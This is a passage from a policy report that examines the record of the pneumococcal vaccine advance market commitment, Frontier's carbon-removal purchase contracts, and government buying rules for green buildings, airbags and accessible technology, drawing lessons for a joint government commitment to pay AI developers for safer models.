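The economists advising the donors had recommended tying each company's share of the fund to the quantity it promised, for the reasons given in the previous section. Snyder and colleagues simulated how this rule would affect a single profit-seeking manufacturer. When capacity had a fixed cost of $4 a dose, the manufacturer supplied all 200 million doses a year under the rule and only 55 million without it. But when the fixed cost was $10 a dose, it supplied nothing under the rule and 32 million doses without it.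 Sponsors who tie money to an ambitious target therefore need a reasonable idea of what it will cost to meet.

The AMC fund paid only the top-up. Most eligible countries contributed as little as $0.20 towards the $3.50 price, and Gavi paid the remaining $3.30 from its ordinary budget. At that rate, Gavi would pay $6.6 billion for the 2 billion doses the AMC was meant to cover, more than four times the AMC fund. Gavi did not have this money when it signed the first contracts, and Dalberg calls the expense a leading cause of Gavi's funding crisis in 2011.

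The health-policy scholar Donald Light criticised the plan early on, explaining in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (Light, 2005) why he thought it was poor advice to governments and foundations. *Advanced Market Commitments* (Navarro, 2019) summarises his objections that the original plan would not secure a lasting supply, and that Gavi later made matters worse by accepting a high price while asking countries to pay so little. Donors rescued Gavi at a conference in June 2011, and people involved told Dalberg that the binding AMC pledges had pressured donors to do so. According to Gavi, the contracts with manufacturers now run until 2029. Supply has therefore lasted longer than Light feared, but only because donors agreed to pay several times what they had legally promised.

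The manufacturers carried much of the risk. They had to supply up to the agreed quantity if asked, but Gavi did not have to buy it. UNICEF guaranteed purchases for only the first three years, at 20, 15 and then 10 percent of the annual quantity. For GSK, the guarantee covered 13.5 million of its 300 million doses. GSK and Pfizer both told Dalberg that these guarantees were too small to affect their decisions. They signed anyway, mostly because of Gavi's forecasts and the donors' evident commitment. AI developers might be harder to persuade in this way, because allied governments have no joint buyer with Gavi's record.

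### What the manufacturers delivered

In March 2010, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, and they later promised more. By early 2014 they had agreed to supply 1.46 billion doses through 2024, according to Gavi's annual report, *Advanced Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*. The second evaluation, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), found that 49 million children had received all three doses by the end of 2014. The new vaccines reached Gavi countries one year after they reached rich ones, compared with nine years for the older pneumococcal vaccine.

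Kremer and colleagues report that 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine by 2016, and Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC* page still lists 60. By 2018, nearly half the children in eligible countries were getting it, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Coverage would have been higher if India, by far the largest eligible country, had not waited until 2017 to introduce the vaccine and then started in only five states.

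Supply fell short of demand for several years. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) puts the shortage at up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) says the shortage delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and that an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. Gavi, in an earlier count that Dalberg cites, attributed more of the delay to the countries themselves. Of 14 countries that were behind schedule in 2012 and 2013, nine were late only because they were not ready, for example because they lacked refrigerated storage. Two were late only because of supply, and both had turned down GSK's available vaccine to wait for Pfizer's.

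Part of the shortage was deliberate. Boston Consulting Group found that UNICEF ordered less than the forecasts called for in its first three rounds of contracts, to save some of the fund for a third manufacturer. GSK and Pfizer expanded more slowly as a result. The donors had a single fund to pay for two goals, getting vaccines to children right away and increasing competition later.

### How much of this the AMC caused

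Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives in the programme's countries. Boston Consulting Group estimated that it had saved 230,000 to 290,000 by 2015. The consultants used two existing computer models, which combine the number of vaccinated children with assumptions about how common and how deadly the disease is. One model gave the low figure and the other gave the high one. The consultants expected the total to pass 3 million by 2030. The AMC's original goal was 7 million, but researchers have since lowered their estimates of how many children the disease kills.

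All these figures measure the effect of the vaccine, including doses that countries would have bought without an AMC. To estimate what the AMC added, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. The calculation is:

extra children vaccinated = Σ (P_t − R_t) · W_t · N_t

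P_t is pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries divided by coverage worldwide, t years after the vaccine's launch. R_t is the same ratio for rotavirus. W_t is worldwide pneumococcal coverage, and N_t is the number of infants in Gavi countries. Suppose that in one year P_t is 0.8, R_t is 0.3, W_t is 40 percent and N_t is 80 million. The formula then gives 16 million extra children vaccinated because of the AMC.

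With the real figures, Gavi countries caught up with the worldwide rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. Over years two to ten, 67 million extra children were vaccinated. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life per dose, that is more than 12 million years of healthy life.

The comparison with rotavirus vaccines probably makes the AMC look better than it was. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had caused a rare but serious bowel problem, and WHO did not recommend the newer ones for all regions until 2009, three years after Kremer and colleagues start counting. For the pneumococcal vaccine they start counting in 2008, although the older version had been on sale since 2000. The figure for health gained per dose comes from a 2011 study, and the toll of pneumococcal disease in poor countries had been falling for two decades before the AMC. However, Kremer and colleagues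 suspect that the AMC would have looked even better in a comparison with the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer.

Boston Consulting Group found that 53 Gavi countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine in its first six years, against 19 each for rotavirus and for Hib, another cause of childhood pneumonia and meningitis. Gavi had learned from the earlier introductions, however, so some improvement was likely even without the AMC. The group also looked at the 50 countries just too rich to qualify for the AMC, of which only 20 had introduced the vaccine. But those countries also lacked Gavi's ordinary support, which was larger than the AMC's. By March 2015, Gavi had spent $1.184 billion on the vaccine from its other funds and $851 million from the AMC.

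Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual". No one knows when companies would have supplied the vaccine without an AMC, or at what price. They argue that the AMC was worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding up vaccination, because at the starting prices the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for just $83. This is a good argument for spending money on the vaccine but a weaker one for using an AMC, because the donors could have given Gavi the same $1.5 billion to buy vaccines in the usual way.

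The companies' own decisions are a more direct test. Pfizer said that the AMC led it to invest more than $100 million in extra capacity. GSK began planning its vaccine plant in Singapore in 2004, before the AMC existed, and told Dalberg that it had always expected to sell large volumes to Gavi countries. Boston Consulting Group concluded that both companies had expanded further because of the AMC, but it relied partly on interviews with the manufacturers, which had an interest in praising a programme that paid them. The AMC probably increased capacity, but nobody can say by how much.

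The AMC did not speed up research on the first two vaccines, according to both evaluations; they arrived when the companies had expected. MSF considers the disease a poor choice for a programme meant to stimulate research, because poor countries lacked the vaccine due to its price. According to Navarro, Light argued in 2009 that the scheme was really an "advanced purchase commitment" that did nothing for new vaccines. The designers reply that they knew this and mainly wanted more capacity, along with quick proof that an AMC could work. That is a fair answer for the first two vaccines. But the AMC's first official objective was to accelerate vaccine development, and the programme offers little evidence that an AMC can do so. It is therefore more informative about two of the AI criteria discussed earlier, testing and security, which developers already work on, than about alignment.

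### Whether the donors paid too much

MSF argues that a price below $3.50 would still have attracted the manufacturers. The designers knew very little about the manufacturers' costs when they set the price. Consultants' estimates of production costs ranged from under $1.00 to over $3.25 a dose, and estimates of the investment each company would need ranged from $50 million to $400 million. The donors also wanted both companies to take part, so that a breakdown at one factory would not cut off the supply, and they believed one had much higher costs than the other. Dalberg estimates that the price was 30 to 40 percent higher because a single price had to be enough for both.

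Dalberg then simulated the decision using what the designers knew at the time. At $3.50, a company that spent $3.00 to make each dose had only about a 60 percent chance of earning a 10 percent return, so the price was reasonable at the time. In hindsight it looks generous, because in most of Dalberg's scenarios companies earned at least the 10 to 20 percent return it assumed they needed. A company with costs of $1.50 a dose could have earned enough at $3.50 without any top-up, provided it sold about 750 million doses.

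Kremer and colleagues reply that production cost is the wrong standard, because a company may also need to recover the cost of its factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. They concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less, since both kept selling when the price fell to $2.90. They still favour paying generously, for the reasons given in the previous section.

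This reply does not justify paying the cheaper producer as much as the expensive one. Separate contracts, which the 2005 plan had recommended for vaccines close to sale, might have avoided the problem. The designers decided against negotiating because they feared accusations of favouritism and thought a scheme with negotiated prices would no longer be a true test of an AMC. Governments that want several AI developers to qualify would also have to choose between a single premium and separate contracts, since a single premium high enough to persuade the most reluctant developer would overpay the rest.

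### Why competition came late

By the time the fund closed in 2020, Pfizer and GSK had received $1.238 billion, or 82 percent of it, according to MSF. The only other company paid was the vaccine manufacturer Serum Institute of India, which was awarded $75 million. Its executive director said he had always expected "maybe a few crumbs left for us".

The designers considered limiting how much of the fund any one company could take, but decided against it because a newcomer with the remaining subsidy to itself would have less reason to undercut the established companies on price. Instead, UNICEF held back part of the fund. Dalberg expected a third manufacturer in 2017, with up to $435 million still available. But Serum, the newcomer, ran into technical and regulatory problems despite grants from the Gates Foundation, and did not qualify until 2019, when $262 million was left.

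The AMC probably did not draw Serum in. One of its executives told Dalberg that the AMC had no influence on the company's decision to start research in 2008, although the prospect of a long-term market was a factor when it registered for the programme. Panacea Biotec, another Indian company, said that its research effort had roughly tripled after the announcement, but it had won no contract by the time the fund closed. Serum's case suggests that a newcomer may need push funding as well as a promised market.

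Serum's arrival lowered the price. GSK and Pfizer had gone from $3.50 to $2.90 over about a decade. *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2020) reports that Serum offered $2.00, a 43 percent cut from the starting price. Two days after Serum signed, the donors withdrew the rest of the money and moved it to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines, according to *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020). A smaller AI developer that needed several years to qualify would want a firmer promise that its share of the money would still be there.

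Gavi used the AMC name again that month. The COVAX AMC was to guarantee sales volumes to makers of effective COVID-19 vaccines and set aside part of the world's supply for poor countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*. *The devil's in the detail*, an appraisal of pandemic financing, warns that people often confuse AMCs with advance purchase commitments, in which a buyer reserves doses from a particular manufacturer. COVAX set out to secure scarce doses of vaccines that rich countries also wanted, so its record provides little evidence about whether a promised subsidy can create a market that would not otherwise exist.

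## What carbon-removal purchase commitments have delivered

Carbon removal is harder to verify than vaccine delivery, where a clinic receives vials and doctors can see over time whether fewer children fall ill. A company that pays to have a ton of carbon dioxide removed from the air receives nothing it can inspect. The gas is invisible, the removal may happen under the sea or on another continent, and one ton is too little to have a detectable effect on the climate. The buyer has to rely on a measurement, usually one that starts from the seller's own data.

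Governments that pay for safer AI would be in a similar position, but they would have no agreed unit to buy. Carbon removal has a big advantage in being sold by the ton of carbon dioxide.

### How Frontier chooses and pays suppliers

Frontier took the idea of an AMC from the pneumococcal vaccine, but it arranges two types of contract between its members and individual suppliers instead of making an open offer at a set price.

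A prepurchase is a small order that buyers pay for before the supplier has removed any carbon, which makes it push funding. Frontier's *Apply*, a guide for suppliers, puts these orders at about $250,000 to $1.5 million. To get one, a company needs laboratory results, a basic cost analysis and an outline of how it will measure its removals. It should also be able to deliver its first tons within a year or two.

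Most of the spending goes to offtakes, agreements under which buyers pay for carbon removal on delivery. A supplier should have tested its technology in real conditions, at least in a small pilot, and be able to deliver 10,000 tons or more within five years. In Frontier's $48.6 million agreement with Stockholm Exergi, a Swedish heat and power company, payment depends on each ton meeting the performance criteria.

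Some suppliers have moved from prepurchases to offtakes. Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground, received a prepurchase for 1,666 tons in 2023 and delivered all of it. It then won an offtake for 152,480 tons, according to Bioenergy News' *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*. This sequence helps with a weakness of the vaccine AMC, which offered newcomers a market but no money to reach it.

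Frontier's template offtake agreement lets a supplier deliver less than it promised without penalty, as long as it delivers a minimum share, according to Latitude Media. Frontier can also check progress before any tons are due. Its contract with Arbor, a Californian startup that will not begin deliveries until 2028, sets technical milestones for the years before then.

Frontier's published criteria require a method that stores carbon for more than 1,000 years and could plausibly cost less than $100 a ton and remove more than half a billion tons a year. Meeting them does not guarantee a sale, because Frontier also considers whether the team can deliver, whether the purchase would diversify its portfolio, and whether buying now would speed the company up. This discretion lets Frontier turn down a product that fits the specification but has little value. It also means that a company cannot be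 sure of a customer when it invests, even if it expects to meet every criterion. Governments that copied this approach would risk the accusations of favouritism that the vaccine AMC's designers feared.

### Tons sold and tons delivered

Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier in 2022 with $925 million (ESG Today, *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*). In June 2026, a group of buyers including Stripe, Google and Anthropic added $915 million (Frontier, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026).

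By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 percent of that amount, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Seven companies delivered about 23,000 tons in 2025, roughly double the 2024 total, and Frontier expected more than 50,000 in 2026. Suppliers will probably beat that forecast, since they delivered 63,800 tons between November 2025 and October 2026.

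The 5 percent figure understates the suppliers' performance because many of the tons are not due for years. A fairer measure would compare deliveries with what suppliers had promised by the same date. They would still fall short on that measure, judging by what Hannah Bebbington, then Frontier's head of deployment, told Latitude Media in 2025. She said that "we knew forecasts were going to be wrong" and that some of the technologies would fail. Delays are common across the industry. The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *Executive summary* (2026) finds that companies have built only 20 percent of planned capacity in recent years.

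Late deliveries have cost Frontier's buyers little, because they still hold most of the money they committed. At the average contract price of about $370 a ton, the tons delivered so far would have cost about $34 million. The actual amount paid will differ, since prices vary and buyers paid for the prepurchases in advance.

Frontier agreed to pay NULIFE, a Canadian company, $44.2 million to remove 122,000 tons of carbon dioxide (Frontier, 2025), which works out to $362 a ton. The table compares this with the price per ton in three other offtake agreements.

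| Supplier | What it does | Contract value | Tons | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaulted Deep | Injects organic waste underground | $58.3 million | 152,480 | $382 |
| NULIFE | Turns waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns | $44.2 million | 122,000 | $362 |
| Arbor | Burns waste wood for electricity and stores the carbon dioxide | $41 million | 116,000 | $353 |
| Planetary | Adds alkaline minerals to seawater | $31.3 million | 115,211 | $272 |

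All four prices are well above the $100 target and show no sign yet of a general fall. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) compares average prices across the market in 2024 and 2025. Direct air capture, in which machines filter carbon dioxide out of the air, rose from $315 to $593 a ton. Bioenergy with carbon capture, Arbor's method, rose from $245 to $364. Adding alkaline minerals to water fell from $451 to $279. These averages rest on a small number of public contracts, so a single deal can move them a lot. Even so, Frontier now expects direct air capture to cost $200 to $300 a ton at very large scale, at least double its $100 target.

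Most of the carbon removal delivered so far has gone to buyers outside Frontier. Rink (2026) found in *Durable CDR Market Update* that suppliers had delivered about 3 percent of the long-lasting carbon removal they had sold. They had delivered 13 percent of what customers other than Microsoft and Frontier's members had bought. Those customers accounted for 17 percent of the tons under contract but had received 90 percent of the tons delivered.

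Frontier's 23,000 tons were less than 2 percent of the 1.25 million tons of carbon removal that registries certified in 2025. The main reason is biochar, a charcoal that producers make from plant waste and usually mix into soil. Biochar made up 80 percent of deliveries that year. It costs about $136 a ton and producers can often make it without a large new plant, but it does not meet Frontier's criteria. Frontier had mostly chosen methods that would take longer to deliver. Governments that want quick results from an AI commitment would have a similar reason to pay for tests that developers already run.

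### How registries measure a ton

In 2022, most of the permanent carbon removal methods Frontier wanted to buy had no agreed rules for measurement. Registries have since verified deliveries for all the main methods. Frontier says permanent carbon removal had no third-party registries or protocols in 2022, but this is slightly overstated, since the Finnish registry Puro.earth began certifying removals such as biochar in 2019.

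A registry publishes rules for measuring each method. It issues one credit per ton, after the removal has happened and an independent auditor has checked the supplier's data. When a buyer counts the credit towards its climate target, the registry "retires" it so that nobody else can claim the same ton. The basic calculation is:

net removal = carbon dioxide stored − carbon dioxide that would have stayed out of the air anyway − emissions from the process

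Suppose a company injects 100 tons of oil made from farm waste, and the oil is 40 percent carbon. Carbon dioxide weighs 44/12 times as much as the carbon in it, so the 40 tons of carbon correspond to about 147 tons of carbon dioxide. If the waste would have kept the equivalent of 10 tons of carbon dioxide in the soil, and the company's trucks and reactor emitted 25 tons, the company can sell about 112 credits.

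An auditor can weigh the oil and have a laboratory test its carbon content, but the two deductions are harder to check. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened to the waste. Johnstone and colleagues note that some plants produce biochar as a by-product, so paying for it may change little. They also list doubts about whether suppliers source their wood and crops sustainably, how long some storage will last, and how much direct air capture emits over its life cycle.

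Carbon removal is hardest to measure when it happens in the open environment. Planetary adds minerals to coastal water to make it less acidic, which lets the sea absorb more carbon dioxide from the air. Frontier (2025) explains that Planetary dissolves the minerals before releasing them, which removes any doubt about whether and when they dissolve. Sensors then monitor the water and computer models estimate how much carbon dioxide the sea takes up, so buyers are paying partly for a modeled estimate. Johnstone and colleagues still see significant uncertainty in this method and in enhanced rock weathering, in which farmers spread crushed rock on their fields. They add that there are few independent studies of how well the newer methods perform.

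Frontier deals with this uncertainty by buying fewer tons than the supplier's best estimate. If a company believes it has removed 1,000 tons but the true figure could be 15 percent lower, Frontier might count only 850. The discount gives suppliers a reason to improve their measurements, because better data lets them sell more tons from the same project. Planetary's contract also requires it to share its data so other companies and scientists can learn from the project.

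Frontier lists the registries and protocols it accepts for offtakes in *Approved issuers and protocols for offtake*. The list links to registries including Isometric and Rainbow, and in some cases to a numbered version of a protocol, such as version 1.1 of Isometric's rules for direct air capture. Numbered versions could also be useful in an AI commitment, because a developer would know exactly which rules it had to meet even while the assessors were working on the next set.

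Frontier started buying before good measurement was in place. At the prepurchase stage, it asked suppliers for only an outline of a measurement protocol, and the first projects produced data that registries could use to write and test their rules. It kept the largest contracts for suppliers with a proper protocol. Verification also seems to have commercial value, because buyers said in a survey that Rink describes that they would pay more for credits from a registry with a good reputation.

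Buyers have changed what they look for as results have come in. Frontier has examined more than 500 companies and now plans to concentrate its new money on about 10 to 15 projects, with contracts that last eight to ten years. Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) describes a shift since early 2025 towards near- and medium-term deliveries, partly to find out which new methods work. These changes are fairly easy to make because each supplier has its own contract, so a company that signed in 2024 keeps its price and the new priorities affect only later deals. If an AMC makes one offer to everybody, its sponsors would have to write the rules for revising it in advance.

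### What happened when the largest buyer cut back

Frontier buys far less carbon removal than Microsoft, which has promised to remove as much carbon dioxide as it has emitted since its founding. Rink puts Microsoft's share of all long-lasting removal sold up to April 2026 at 78.5 percent, and Johnstone and colleagues put it at 82 percent for 2024 and 2025 alone. Latitude Media's *Microsoft is the carbon removal market* cites an estimate of 93 percent for 2025. Estimates differ with the type of credit they cover.

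In April 2026, Microsoft employees began calling carbon-removal suppliers to say the company was pausing purchases. One supplier heard that the reason was financial, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that at least three suppliers lost contracts they were still negotiating. Another was advised to check its existing contracts in case Microsoft tried to end those too.

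Microsoft bought 8.55 million tons of carbon removal up to mid-July 2026, about 80 percent less than in the same period of 2025. ESG Post's *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%* (2026) links the cut to Microsoft's spending on AI infrastructure. Microsoft still agreed in May to buy 650,000 tons from BioCirc, a Danish biogas company, and a spokesperson later described any adjustments as "part of our disciplined approach, not a change in ambition", according to *Microsoft Cuts Carbon Removal Buying by 80%* (2026).

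Total sales fell by 66 percent to 18 million tons over the same months, in a count that appears to include forestry. These figures imply that Microsoft's purchases dropped by about 34 million tons and total sales by about 35 million, so other buyers did not make up the difference.

Suppliers with signed contracts were in a much better position than those without. Giana Amador of the Carbon Removal Alliance, an industry group, told Axios in *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) that Microsoft had already committed to buying tens of millions of tons, most of which had not yet been delivered. She said these deals would support the industry for several years. Microsoft had never promised to keep signing new ones, so companies that had planned around future orders had no contract to enforce.

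A group of buyers can also depend heavily on one member. Frontier has not disclosed how much each company is contributing to its new round, according to *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news agency CNA. If one government supplied most of the money for an AI commitment, developers would reasonably judge the commitment by that government's reliability. The commitment would be more dependable if each government were separately bound to pay its own share, even if another left.

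### Why Frontier now wants governments to take over

Each new Frontier deal needs a believable account of how public policy will cover the cost of removal by the time the contract ends. The policy might be an emissions-trading system that accepts removals, a regulation that requires an industry to use a removal method, or direct government spending. Frontier will favour places that have passed such policies or probably will.

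Frontier estimates that removing billions of tons of carbon a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars annually. Burgess (2026) argues in *Private demand cannot scale carbon sequestration* that companies will never pay that much for a public benefit. The good publicity has some value to them, but not enough to justify the expense. In 2025, the world's 2,000 largest public companies spent about $4 trillion on marketing, while all buyers together spent about $1 billion on the carbon credits they retired.

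Government support for suppliers has so far been mixed. *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* (Schumer, 2026) reports that the United States has delayed a federal programme to buy removals, cancelled several planned direct-air-capture hubs and put others on hold. Canada has started buying removals. Denmark and Sweden are among the countries that have passed laws to create demand, and both have subsidised suppliers that also sell to large companies. Denmark has supported BioCirc, and in 2025 the Swedish Energy Agency awarded Stockholm Exergi up to 20 billion kronor (nearly $2 billion) over 15 years, roughly 40 times the value of Frontier's contract with the same company.

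Rink does not expect public policy to replace Microsoft's demand in the next few years, so some suppliers may run out of money before governments step in. An AI commitment would avoid this gap because governments would be the buyers from the start, but no one would take over the cost from them later.

### Whether Frontier caused the industry to grow

Frontier says about a dozen companies were working on carbon removal when it launched and hundreds are now. Sales of long-lasting removal rose from 0.6 million tons in 2022 to 29 million in 2025, according to Climeworks (2026), a direct-air-capture company. Frontier's buyers bought only about 4 percent of the tons sold over those four years.

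A small early buyer can still matter a lot if others follow it. Frontier reports in its *Annual update 2024* that its members were the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases, and the first to sign an offtake agreement with 9 of the 11 companies that had one. But Frontier picks companies it expects to succeed, and some of them would have found another first customer.

Other buyers and governments also supported carbon removal during this period. Microsoft bought about 20 times as many tons as Frontier. In 2022, the United States raised its tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it underground to $180 a ton. The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *Demonstration and upscaling* describes public programmes in several countries that help pay for demonstration projects.

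Comparing removal methods gives some idea of Frontier's effect. Biochar received no Frontier offtakes, yet the number of biochar credits issued by registries doubled, from about 389,000 in 2024 to 794,000 in 2025. According to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*, deliveries from its suppliers grew by a factor of 2.3. That is only slightly faster than biochar's growth, and from a far smaller base. Direct air capture credits fell from 953 to 848 despite Frontier's support.

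The evidence is more favourable for methods that had hardly any customers before. Frontier's members signed the first commercial deals for enhanced rock weathering and for adding alkaline minerals to the ocean. Credits for rock weathering rose from 1,370 to 19,804, and those for adding alkalinity to water rose from zero to 3,323. Frontier probably brought these methods and the rules for measuring them to market sooner, even if it had little to do with the millions of tons that Microsoft bought from bioenergy plants.

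A better test would compare companies that narrowly won a Frontier contract with companies that narrowly missed one. Frontier has examined more than 500 companies, so there must be some of each. If the two groups were similar beforehand, later differences in their funding and deliveries would be a reasonable estimate of what a contract adds. There are too few frontier AI developers for governments to run this test on them. Governments could instead record each developer's testing and security practices before announcing the commitment, and later check whether the practices it pays for improved faster than the others.

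## Government buying rules that changed products on the wider market

Frontier AI developers also sell to customers other than governments, so a joint commitment would do far more good if its criteria also changed the models those customers use. This could happen if developers decide that making one model for everyone is easier than making two, or if private buyers start asking for the same certificate. Governments have hoped for this spillover when buying buildings, cars, software and computers, but researchers have seldom measured whether it happened. The most careful measurement is of buildings in California.

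### Green public buildings in California

LEED is a rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings that the nonprofit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A building earns points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up a polluted site. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had some kind of green-building ordinance. Most of these ordinances applied only to the city's own buildings and did not bind private developers.

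Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested whether private developers followed anyway. They counted the private buildings that developers registered for LEED certification in 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. The cities that adopted a rule were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so Simcoe and Toffel compared each one with cities that had a similar population and a similar share of drivers who owned a Toyota Prius. They left out the four largest cities, which had no comparable cities, and seven that also regulated private buildings. This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 without.

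They then estimated the equation

Y = α + β · E + γ · X + ε

Y is the number of private buildings registered in a city by 2008, and E is the number of years since the city adopted its rule, or zero if it never did. X stands for other influences, such as income and the amount of construction, and ε stands for chance. β is the number of extra private registrations for each year of the rule. The estimate was 2.1, or about 30 percent of the average city's total of 7.4.

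Developers in neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own also registered more buildings, by about 12 percent. This helps to exclude faster permits as the explanation. A city that wants green public buildings may also speed up permits for green private projects, but it can't do so in the next town.

Comparing the same cities before and after the rule gives weaker evidence. Private registrations still grew faster in the cities that adopted a rule, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero. The estimate for the 80 neighbouring cities was statistically significant. However, architects and builders in those neighbouring cities had begun to earn LEED qualifications faster before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about the coming rules may explain the early start.

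In their explanation of the spillover, architects do not want to pay for LEED training until developers ask for it, and developers do not want to plan a LEED building until local architects know how to design one. A city that orders several such buildings gives architects a reason to train, and private developers can then hire them. Cities with a rule gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than similar cities without one, although this estimate was less certain. If the rule had mainly made people aware of LEED, its effect on private buildings should have been larger in greener cities, but it was not.

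To test whether developers and architects respond to each other, Simcoe and Toffel looked at buying rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Such a rule should affect local developers only by increasing the number of trained architects in the region. Private registrations rose where the rules had increased that number. In a separate test, each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. The first test fails if people in cities 40 miles apart share tastes that the data don't measure, which seems quite possible in California.

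AI assessment has a similar problem. Few organisations can assess a frontier model because few customers pay for assessments, so a bank that wanted one would struggle to find an assessor. If governments paid for regular assessments, more assessors would become available, and private buyers could also hire them.

But green building had advantages that AI safety may lack. LEED buildings command rents three to five percent higher, while the extra design work and paperwork cost only about $30,000 for a typical project. Governments also account for a large share of construction spending. Private customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect outsiders, such as those against the theft of a model. Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations, not energy use, so their study doesn't show whether the buildings were better for the environment. They warn that a sharp threshold may lead suppliers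 that would have done more to do just enough to meet it.

### Airbags in government cars

In the early 1980s, American carmakers were not selling cars with airbags, and the head of Chrysler publicly opposed them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, asked for bids on a fleet of sedans with driver-side airbags. Only Ford bid, and it supplied 5,000 Tempos of the 1985 model year.

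The motor pool paid for the cars and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, paid for the airbags, in an arrangement that resembled a top-up. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors, put the extra cost at $1,050 a car, which makes about $5.25 million in all.

Secretary of Transportation Dole also hoped that the government's order would encourage manufacturers to sell airbags to anyone who wanted one and encourage companies to buy them for their own fleets (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985). Ford did begin to offer airbags to the public on the Tempo, and several insurance companies bought some. GSA ordered another 1,500 cars in 1987 for $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*, 1987). A year later, Chrysler made driver airbags standard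 on six of its car lines (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988).

The government fleet also provided evidence that airbags worked on ordinary roads. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which an airbag inflated, 126 in Tempos and the rest in police cars that had airbags under a parallel programme. Roberts knew of none that had failed to inflate when it should have. No one in those crashes was known to have suffered an injury worse than "serious" on the standard medical scale. Two airbags went off in parked, empty cars, and the manufacturers changed both designs. The fleet was large enough to test whether airbags were reliable, though GAO had warned that it would be too small to show statistically how many injuries they prevent.

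It is hard to say how much the order contributed to the spread of airbags, because a regulation arrived at almost the same time. In July 1984, a few months before Ford's first deliveries, the government required carmakers to phase in automatic protection between 1987 and 1990, according to *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use*, a federal report. Carmakers could comply with either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. The order may help explain why some of them chose airbags, since Ford had already built thousands and the government had published their record, but it does not explain why carmakers installed automatic protection at all.

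A buying standard can also become law. Before 1967, the steering column in most American cars was a rigid pole that could crush the driver's chest in a crash. Safety rules for every new car took effect in January 1968 and, according to NHTSA, essentially incorporated a GSA standard for government cars that was three months older. NHTSA estimates that columns built to absorb the impact cut driver deaths in frontal crashes by about 12 percent. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors had already put such columns in their 1967 models, so the GSA standard was not the only cause of the change, but it gave regulators requirements they could adopt quickly. AI criteria that governments had already used in purchasing for several years could help legislators in the same way.

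### Accessible technology under Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. An agency may buy something else if compliance would be an "undue burden". The law places no duty on the companies that make the technology.

*Making Federal Information Technology Accessible* (Yukins, 2004) explains that the law's supporters had different aims. Disability advocates hoped the government's buying power would make all technology accessible, including what private companies and households buy. Many in Congress only wanted federal employees with disabilities to have the same access as their colleagues. Congress never chose between the two aims or decided who would pay.

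An official assessment that Yukins cites put the cost to society at between $177 million and $1.068 billion a year. Employees with disabilities could do more, which would raise federal productivity by at most $466 million. At that maximum, the net result would range from a gain of $289 million to a loss of $602 million. The benefits would be larger if accessible products also spread to private users, but the assessment did not establish that the benefits would exceed the costs.

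There are signs that accessible products spread to the wider market. A year after the rules took effect, Microsoft wrote that any technology company that wanted federal business had to make accessibility a priority. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that vendors had to document how far their products met the federal standard, and that other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents. By this account, vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Tillipman is a specialist in procurement law and the account is plausible, but nobody has measured Section 508's effect on the wider market as Simcoe and Toffel did for LEED. Accessibility might have improved anyway as the web grew and other disability laws took effect.

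The cost argument applies only partly to AI. Training a second frontier model for private customers would be extremely expensive, so whatever a developer does during training will reach all its customers. But safeguards added after training are much easier to switch on for one customer and off for another.

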